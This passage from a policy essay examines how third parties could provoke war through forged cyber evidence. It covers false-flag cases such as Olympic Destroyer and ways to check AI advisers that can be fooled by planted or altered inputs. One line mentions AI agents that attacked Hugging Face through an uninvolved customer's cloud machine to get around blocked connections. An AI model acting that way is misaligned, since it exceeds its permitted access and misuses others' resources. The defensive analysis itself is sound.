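| Y | 0.6 | 0.1 | 53% | 0.1 | 40% |
| Z | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18% | 0.1 | 13% |
| No attack | 0.02 | 0.7 | 12% | 0.5 | 7% |

If the defender retaliates only when it is at least 50 per cent sure who attacked, Y would have faced retaliation before the change but not after it. Y therefore has more reason to attack, and if it does, suspicion of X and Z falls. Baliga and colleagues prove that this process settles at a single equilibrium. Suspicion depends on how often each suspect attacks relative to the others, so if all of them attacked twice as often, none would become less suspect.

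In a crisis, the defender already expects an attack from its rival, which lowers its suspicion of everybody else before a third party has forged anything. The model probably understates a third party's temptation to attack, because its attackers care only about their own gains and whether they suffer retaliation. The instigator of a catalytic war also benefits when the defender punishes the wrong country.

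But the model has only one victim. Baliga and colleagues suggest future work on a model in which states both attack and defend, so that one mistaken retaliation provokes another and the fighting spreads. Two-sided provocation would need a similar model, with two defenders making opposite mistakes about the same events.

### Impostors and better detection

Baliga and colleagues also let one attacker imitate the others. Other things being equal, the attacker most often imitates a suspect that is aggressive, easy to copy, or easy to detect and identify. Being easy to detect and identify matters because when a country's attacks usually leave clear traces, a trace that points to it is convincing and leaves little suspicion of an impostor.

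A catalytic instigator has less choice about whom to imitate, because it must look like B to set A against B. The plan should work best when B has a reputation for attacks and a recognisable way of carrying them out.

Frequently imitating a state eventually stops provoking retaliation, because victims become less sure who attacked them. Baliga and colleagues cite GhostNet, a network of computer intrusions that researchers traced to China in 2009. The researchers could not rule out criminals, patriotic volunteers or another state operating from Chinese territory. American officials appear to have been very reluctant to retaliate in such cases, partly because so many others could use China's reputation to hide their own attacks, and this reluctance protects China whether or not it is responsible.

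Better detection can make attacks more common. In one example, the defender retaliates only when it is more than 75 per cent sure who attacked, and it misses a third of the first attacker's attacks. Better sensors then let it detect them all, but the newly detected attacks look like the second attacker's work. A trace that used to prove the second attacker's guilt now leaves the defender only 38 per cent sure that the second attacker is responsible, so it no longer retaliates when it finds one. The second attacker then takes every opportunity to attack, which makes the first attacker's traces ambiguous too. In the end, both attack whenever they can and the defender never retaliates.

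Even perfect proof can backfire if the defender has it for only some attacks. In a second example, with a single attacker, the attack rate rises from 25 to 33 per cent when the defender becomes able to prove a quarter of attacks beyond doubt. Because some real attacks now leave conclusive traces, a weaker trace is more likely to be a false alarm, and the defender retaliates less often when a weaker trace is all it has. In the model, fewer false alarms always help, and so does detecting more attacks if the defender also identifies the attackers correctly. An AI adviser that flagged many more intrusions but guessed at the culprits could therefore be worse than having no adviser.

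### Solar Sunrise

The American investigation of the 1998 intrusions, which the Pentagon called Solar Sunrise, shows how a crisis affects whom investigators suspect. The National Security Archive (2023) describes it using declassified documents. From 1 to 26 February, intruders got into at least 11 unclassified Defense Department systems while the United States was sending 2,000 marines and a third aircraft carrier to the Gulf. George Tenet, then head of the CIA, later testified that the intruders had reached the logistics and administrative systems needed to deploy American forces.

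Investigators found that the intruders had passed through Emirnet, an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates and one of the few gateways into Iraq. In the model's terms, both numbers made Iraq a likely suspect, because it had a reason to attack and an Iraqi attack would probably have left this trace. According to Baliga and colleagues, a US strike team sent to Abu Dhabi found only a room full of servers that the intruders had used as a relay.

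Investigators took three weeks to identify the culprits as two teenagers in California and an older one in Israel who guided them. (Acton's account includes a Canadian.) Nobody had considered them likely suspects, and the formula can divide suspicion only among suspects the defender has thought of. As far as these accounts show, they had not tried to frame Iraq, but an instigator who wanted to could have chosen the same route on purpose.

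The United States did not retaliate against Iraq for the intrusions, and three weeks was soon enough to correct the mistake, but that would be much too slow in a missile crisis. A rule that holds a government responsible for every cyberattack from its territory would have made matters worse, because it would have made the Emirates responsible for the work of teenagers in California and Israel. Baliga and colleagues criticise such proposals because a server's location is weak evidence of who is using it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked partly through a cloud machine that an uninvolved customer was renting, apparently to get around blocked connections, but this could also have led investigators to the wrong party.

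### Olympic Destroyer

In February 2018, destructive software called Olympic Destroyer, which contained deliberately forged clues to its origin, hit the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. Within days, according to CCDCOE's *Olympic Destroyer (2018)*, research teams had found features that experts associated with hackers from China, Russia and North Korea. Such features can mislead because hackers reuse one another's code for convenience, and some copy it to confuse investigators, according to Cisco Talos, a security research group.

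Somebody forged the best clue that Lazarus, a group linked to North Korea, was behind Olympic Destroyer. Many Windows programs contain a hidden record of the tools that built them. Kaspersky, a Russian security company, found that the record in the part of Olympic Destroyer that wiped files was identical to one in earlier Lazarus software. But the record listed tools from the late 1990s, and the program contained code that only a 2010 version of those tools could have produced, so somebody had copied the record from the Lazarus software. Kaspersky also found a later version with a genuine record, and concluded that the attackers had probably been in a hurry and forgotten to forge it.

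The forgers chose an obscure feature that investigators would be proud to find. Vitaly Kamluk of Kaspersky told SecurityWeek that the attackers expected someone to find it and counted on the forgery being very hard to prove. Kaspersky's analysts noticed the match on 13 February, four days after the attack, but held off blaming Lazarus because the match seemed too good to be true.

Exposing the forgery did not show who made it. Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* left open who was responsible, but noted that some of the methods resembled those of a Russian-speaking group called Sofacy. American officials blamed the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, and said it had also used North Korean internet addresses. Baliga and colleagues think the choice of North Korea fits their model well, because its earlier hack of Sony Pictures had made it a prime suspect.

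The attack resembles one-sided provocation, since an outsider posed as North Korea to attack South Korea. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the outsider wanted the two Koreas to fight, and avoiding blame is enough to explain the disguise. Experts distrusted the planted clue after only four days, but in a crisis that could be long enough for an instigator who did want a war.

### Would related advisers blame the same culprit?

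Olympic Destroyer misled an automated system before people corrected the error. Security Affairs quotes Kaspersky's statement that its system for comparing malicious software reported a 100 per cent match with Lazarus and no overlap with anything else. The two records did match, but the system could not check whether someone had planted one to be found. Although the system was not a language model, an adviser that read its output could easily have reported that North Korea was responsible.

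If two related advisers both accepted the same planted clue, they would tend to name the same culprit, which would not set two rivals against each other. An instigator would still need to plant a separate false flag in each state's networks. A shared weakness would make this easier because a method of forgery that worked on one adviser would probably work on the other.

Two advisers can also accuse each other's governments by reasoning in exactly the same way. Suppose a third party, C, breaks into both states' networks during a crisis. Before seeing the evidence, each government thinks its rival is eight times as likely as C to be responsible. The intruder leaves a genuine trace, which is four times as likely to appear if C did it as if the rival did. The rival is still twice as likely as C to be responsible, so each adviser reports a 67 per cent chance that the other state did it. Neither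 adviser has misread the evidence, and two advisers built from unrelated models would reach the same result if they began with the same suspicions.

Common lineage would do more harm if it led both advisers to leave C off the list of suspects, as American investigators left out the teenagers. Each adviser would then put the chance of the rival's guilt close to 100 per cent. Models trained on the same public reports on hacking have been given much more material about a few notorious states than about obscure groups or AI agents that act for themselves. Unrelated models probably have the same gap in their training data.

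Training on the same public text can also protect both sides. Kaspersky published its account of the forged record, so any model trained on the public web since then has probably learned that such records can be faked. To mislead both advisers, a forger would need a trick that nobody had yet described.

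## Ways to keep a planted falsehood from causing war

Investigators may need weeks to identify an instigator, and a crisis may not last that long. Most safeguards are therefore meant to stop a false alarm from leading to an attack, whoever caused the alarm. Some date from the Cold War and help two governments talk. Others concern what officials do with an AI adviser's answer before acting on it.

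### Reassurance between Washington and Moscow

Schelling wanted reassurance after an accident or a third party's mischief. In its simplest form, one side would tell the other that something had gone wrong, that it knew this was an accident, and that the other side should sit still for now. He also suggested keeping observers ready to go wherever the host country invited them and report home what they saw. In an emergency, governments might briefly accept inspections they would refuse at any other time. But observers could do harm if what they saw helped their own country target the host's missiles.

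Reassurance alone does not bring forces down from alert. Two countries on high alert deter each other, but whichever stands down first gives the other a chance to strike. Staying on alert is also dangerous, because accidents become more likely and people read more into them. Schelling proposed that both sides stand down together, on a schedule each had thought about beforehand. Provoking two rivals at once would create this problem, since both would be on alert. Even if the forgery were exposed, neither would know when the other would stand down.

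Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963. It proved useful in June 1967, when Israeli forces attacked the American intelligence ship *Liberty* off the Egyptian coast and killed 34 people. Israel said it had mistaken the ship for an Egyptian one. President Lyndon Johnson sent aircraft towards the *Liberty*, within sight of the Soviet fleet, and used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that they were going only to investigate. He was thus able to explain promptly a military movement that a third country had caused. However, Johnson already knew who had attacked the ship, which the victim of a good deception would not.

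The 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents requires each superpower to tell the other immediately about any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear explosion and could lead to nuclear war. Each must also notify the other if its missile-warning systems detect unidentified objects or show signs of interference. These terms are well suited to third-party meddling because a government can send the warning without knowing who is responsible. However, they would not cover a forged order or a false report about ships and troops.

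The wider 1973 Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War committed the two governments to urgent consultations whenever a dispute seemed to risk nuclear war between them, even if the dispute was between other countries. Four months later, during the Arab-Israeli war, Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev hinted that he might send troops to the region unilaterally. American officials raised the alert level of their forces worldwide before answering his letter. The crisis passed, but the promise to consult had not stopped a worried government from raising its alert level first.

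On 10 March 1981 Senator Sam Nunn wrote to General Richard Ellis, the head of Strategic Air Command, which ran the United States' nuclear bombers and land-based missiles. According to Nunn's own account in the Congressional Record, *Excerpt from Senate Debate of S. 2248, DOD Authorization for FY 83* (1982), he asked whether American command systems could identify the source of a third party's attack that could set off a nuclear exchange between the superpowers, and how well the Soviet Union could do so. He also asked for other scenarios worth studying and for ideas about arms control. In another version of the story, he asked about a third party's attack disguised as Soviet. None of the four questions in his own account mentions a disguise, though the one about the source would cover it.

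A study group worked on the questions for months, and Nunn went to Omaha in July to hear the results. According to his unclassified summary, both superpowers would have to "dramatically" improve their warning systems and their ability to work out what kind of attack had taken place in order to cope with a third party's nuclear device. The answer for both countries was therefore close to no. But the study was about real nuclear explosions, including bombs delivered by unconventional means, so it offers little guidance on false reports of an attack.

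Nunn also argued that the ability to trace an attack would discourage anyone hoping to provoke a confrontation. Few other safeguards are based on the premise that a third party wants the two states to fight. He proposed a multinational military centre to monitor and contain nuclear weapons used by third parties or terrorists, and a forum for the superpowers to share what they knew about such weapons. The Senate accepted his amendment requiring the Pentagon to study both ideas.

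The nuclear risk reduction centres that the two governments agreed to create in September 1987 were more modest. Each country staffed its own, and they have mostly exchanged routine notices, such as warnings of missile tests. Regular use keeps a line working and its staff in practice, whereas leaders reserved the hotline for emergencies.

### Checking what an AI adviser reports

A government that catches a falsehood early may never need the hotline. The easiest way to catch one is to trace each alarming claim to its original source before anyone acts on it, as officials did only at the last moment with the Chinese ship. This stops officials on both sides from acting before anybody finds the error, which the provocation depends on. A ministry could require its adviser to cite a source for every statement and to mark those that rest on a single source. Tracing fails when the source is itself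 a convincing forgery. Intelligence agencies also conceal where their best material comes from, so the analyst who most needs to trace a claim may not be allowed to.

**Sensors and people that do not depend on the same model** can expose a false warning before a leader acts on it. The National Security Archive quotes Robert Gates, who later became defence secretary, on a false alarm during Jimmy Carter's presidency. At three in the morning, the military assistant William Odom called Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, to say that some 250 Soviet missiles had been launched at the United States. Odom then called again and raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski knew that the president would have between three and seven minutes to order retaliation. One minute before Brzezinski meant to telephone Carter, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no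 launches.

Those systems could settle the question because the claim was about missiles in flight. Radar cannot show whether an enemy has secretly ordered an attack for the next day. Sensors also cannot expose a falsehood that has already put the rival on alert, so officials need to check the original claim as well as the rival's current behaviour.

People also stop being an independent check once they have read the adviser's summary. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”* points out that keeping a human "in the loop" of nuclear command has historically meant that a person verifies and analyses the warning information, as well as deciding whether to launch. A promise to keep people in charge of the launch decision protects much less if a model has already done the analysis. One remedy is for a few analysts to write down their own judgement before they see the model's,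 though a ministry short of time will be tempted to skip this.

**Consulting a model of different lineage** addresses the vulnerability that the two advisers are assumed to share, but the benefit may be small. Suppose that a leading model accepts 10 per cent of false reports, and that its government acts only when a second model agrees. If the second is an equally good model from another company, and their errors have the correlation of 0.56 that Hossain and colleagues measured for judging answers, both will accept about 6 per cent of false reports. A small open model's errors have a correlation of only 0.07 with a leading model's. Pairing the two would reduce the figure to about 4 per cent, even if the small model were wrong a third of the time. But the small model would then also reject a third of the genuine warnings, and officials would soon stop consulting it.

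These figures are for ordinary mistakes. A second commercial model would often have been no help against the altered pictures that Nie and colleagues made.

If each government relies on a single AI adviser, advisers of different lineages make it likelier that one government stays calm, but the other may still attack. Fewer inputs will fool either government if each consults several different models. However, there are few leading models, and two governments that each consulted all of them would again share the same weaknesses.

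**Slower decisions** give every other check time to work. A government could forbid changing its alert level because of an AI-assisted report until a separate team has examined the report. For a boarding at sea, a few hours' delay does little harm. American nuclear planners, however, prepared for faster decisions. Under Carter and Ronald Reagan, they added options to the official war plan for launching before enemy warheads landed, according to records published by the National Security Archive (2019). Odom was among the insiders who criticised hurried launches on electronic warning.

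Waiting helps only if better evidence arrives in the meantime, and an instigator can use the delay to plant more forgeries. A commander at sea who thinks an attack is minutes away may also disregard a rule made in the capital.

**Forces that can survive a first strike**, the remedy Schelling proposed, make officials less likely to act on the deception, though they do not prevent it. He noted that such forces compete for money with better warning systems, and that a country that saves on command and communications may leave itself open to confusion and mischief. Hardened silos and submarines also take many years to build, and they would not prevent a clash between two patrols.

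A planted falsehood could undermine this protection too. If an adviser wrongly reported that the enemy could now track the country's submarines, leaders might feel as vulnerable as if it were true and become more willing to strike first.

Schelling's last safeguard applies after the others have failed. A government that still controls some of its forces and can still communicate may be able to end a war that began by mistake. He expected people who suspected an accident to care less about revenge and more about limiting the damage. The same should be true of two governments that learned, after the first exchange of fire, that somebody had deceived them both. Schelling admitted that preparing for a limited war might make an enemy less afraid to start one.

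### Telling a rival about a shared weakness

A state that finds a flaw in its AI adviser has a selfish reason to warn a rival whose adviser may share it. Suppose state A discovers that a certain kind of altered document fools its adviser, and suspects that state B's adviser, built on the same open model, has the same flaw. If A repairs its own system and says nothing, a document of that kind can no longer fool both governments, and A would be able to reassure B. But the document could still fool B into attacking A.

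A also has reasons not to warn B. B's specialists could guess from the warning which model A's adviser is built on, then search a public copy for flaws that A has not found. A would also give up a way of deceiving B's commanders in a war. And B might suspect a trick, particularly if the warning came with a proposed repair.

Let L be A's loss if B attacks by mistake, q the amount by which a warning would lower the chance of such an attack, and g the value to A of keeping the flaw secret. A should warn B if qL is greater than g. If L is 10,000 times as large as g, a reduction of more than one in 10,000 is enough, so the case for disclosure looks strong whenever secrecy might lead to nuclear war. But nobody can measure q. The intelligence agency that hopes to exploit the flaw has a fairly clear idea of g, so its advice may prevail.

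Governments already face a similar choice with flaws in ordinary software. American agencies have a formal procedure for deciding whether to tell the maker about a flaw or keep it for spying, and the White House published the rules in 2017. Keeping a flaw secret is risky because others may learn to exploit it. Somebody obtained and leaked EternalBlue, a tool that the US National Security Agency had used to exploit a flaw in Windows. North Korean and then Russian hackers built it into the 2017 attacks WannaCry and NotPetya, which spread around the world. A third party could likewise steal or rediscover a weakness that one state was saving for use against the other.

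A government can report a software flaw to the maker without admitting that it uses the product, and the maker then repairs it for all its customers, including rivals. This also works for published models. A could report what it found to the developer, or to a university laboratory that tests many models, and B would learn of it without learning what A's adviser was built on.

This works less well for models than for ordinary software. A programmer can often correct a faulty line of code completely, but further training may only make an attack on a model less reliable. Copies that ministries have tuned and put on closed networks do not update themselves, so until the ministries act, a public notice helps the instigator as much as it helps them. One rival could also learn of the weakness well before the other if the model's developer came under a rule like China's, which since 2021 has required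 makers of network products to report flaws to the government within two days.

Rivals can also share a method of protection and keep the details to themselves. In the early 1960s, American officials told their Soviet counterparts about the coded locks that the United States was fitting to nuclear weapons to prevent unauthorised use, hoping that Moscow would build its own. Rivals could similarly share tests for AI advisers instead of flaws. A could give B a procedure for checking a model against a class of forged or altered inputs, and B could run it in private without reporting the result. That would disclose little about either adviser, though a good test would also give B ideas for attacks.

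Beijing and Washington may be moving towards something like this. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before their release. But the stated aims leave some room for mistrust. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials valued such talks partly for what they reveal about China's progress and vulnerabilities, which gives Beijing a reason to say little.

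### American and Chinese talks

China and the United States have less practice at this than the Cold War superpowers had. *China-U.S. Cyber-Nuclear C3 Stability* (Perkovich, Levite and colleagues, 2021) reports on a joint study by the Carnegie Endowment and the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies of cyber threats to nuclear command and communications. In his foreword, Chen Dongxiao, president of the Shanghai institutes, lists "cyber threats from third parties", probing for weaknesses and a lack of trust among the things that make cyber operations more dangerous to nuclear stability. In another foreword, Thomas Carothers of Carnegie shares Acton's worry that officials who discover spying in such systems may mistake it for the start of an attack. A third party that broke into a nuclear command network would benefit from the same mistake, whatever its purpose.

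Perkovich and colleagues also describe why agreement is hard. The United States wants China to acknowledge that it has offensive cyber weapons, and China wants the United States to acknowledge that superior American cyber weapons could threaten the Chinese deterrent. Chinese officials think the two governments must trust each other before they can settle particular disputes, while American officials think governments build trust through concrete steps, often of self-restraint. A warning about a shared weakness in AI advisers would fit the American view, but Chinese officials might think it came too early to be believable.

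*Advancing human control of military AI*, published by the Washington think tank Brookings in September 2026, contains proposals for the United States and China modelled partly on nuclear arms control. Baptista and Chen (2026) report in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* that Melanie Sisson of Brookings would let only humans start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or vital infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai would forbid AI to decide on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. He also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries cannot use the same words for very different practices.

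Most of this addresses AI that takes action itself, whereas people decide whether to act on a misled adviser's advice. Jiang's proposal for a military hotline on AI incidents is more relevant. One government could use it to say that an unusual operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation before the other treated it as an attack. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

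A call might also go unanswered. Chinese officials refused American calls on the existing military line in February 2023, after a Chinese balloon had crossed the United States. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted by Baptista and Chen, says that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to Washington until the top leaders decide on a response, which may take days or longer. A planted falsehood would do its damage during that delay.

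The two governments did agree on a channel later that month. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, compares their public statements after Xi Jinping's visit to the White House. The American statement announced a "Super Intelligence" dialogue and a communication channel for incidents involving super intelligence. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) describes the same channel as one for AI-related incidents. The Trump administration prefers the term "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the two statements may differ only in wording. But neither makes clear whether the channel would cover a forged document that had fooled an ordinary language model.

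Lonergan classes the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps to make rivals more transparent to each other. They have no means of verification or enforcement. *Before the first AI crisis*, by Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), says that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. Trade officials, rather than the officers who would handle a false alarm, have led the talks so far. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the first session took place within the two countries' economic and trade consultations. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that no public statement had specified who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

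The governments had planned the next round of talks for November, but no public account of it seems to have appeared. The two presidents did meet in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Xi called for closer coordination on AI's security risks, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Bessent said the next day that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. This goes further than Biden and Xi's 2024 statement. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, points out that the earlier statement covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons, not other uses of AI in nuclear command. Even the wider promise would not have prevented the near-boarding of the Chinese ship,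 since people were involved at every step.

A channel between the rivals would help most against two-sided provocation by letting them compare evidence. Suppose a third party, C, breaks into the networks of both states, A and B, and leaves each 67 per cent sure that the other did it. Suppose also that A sees a 50 per cent chance that C, if guilty, would have broken into both networks, and a 5 per cent chance that B, if guilty, would stage or invent a matching intrusion. When B reports that it too has had an intruder, A's belief in B's guilt falls to about 17 per cent. But if A sees a 50 per cent chance that a guilty B would make such a report, its belief stays at 67 per cent.

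Governments that expect each other to lie have little reason to trust a bare denial or a claim to have been targeted too. A channel between them would have to carry evidence that a guilty state would find hard to fake, such as the intruder's software or the planted file itself. Sharing that evidence would reveal something about what each side's systems can detect. Specialists in both capitals would also need authority to compare the material within hours, before either government had decided what to say in public.
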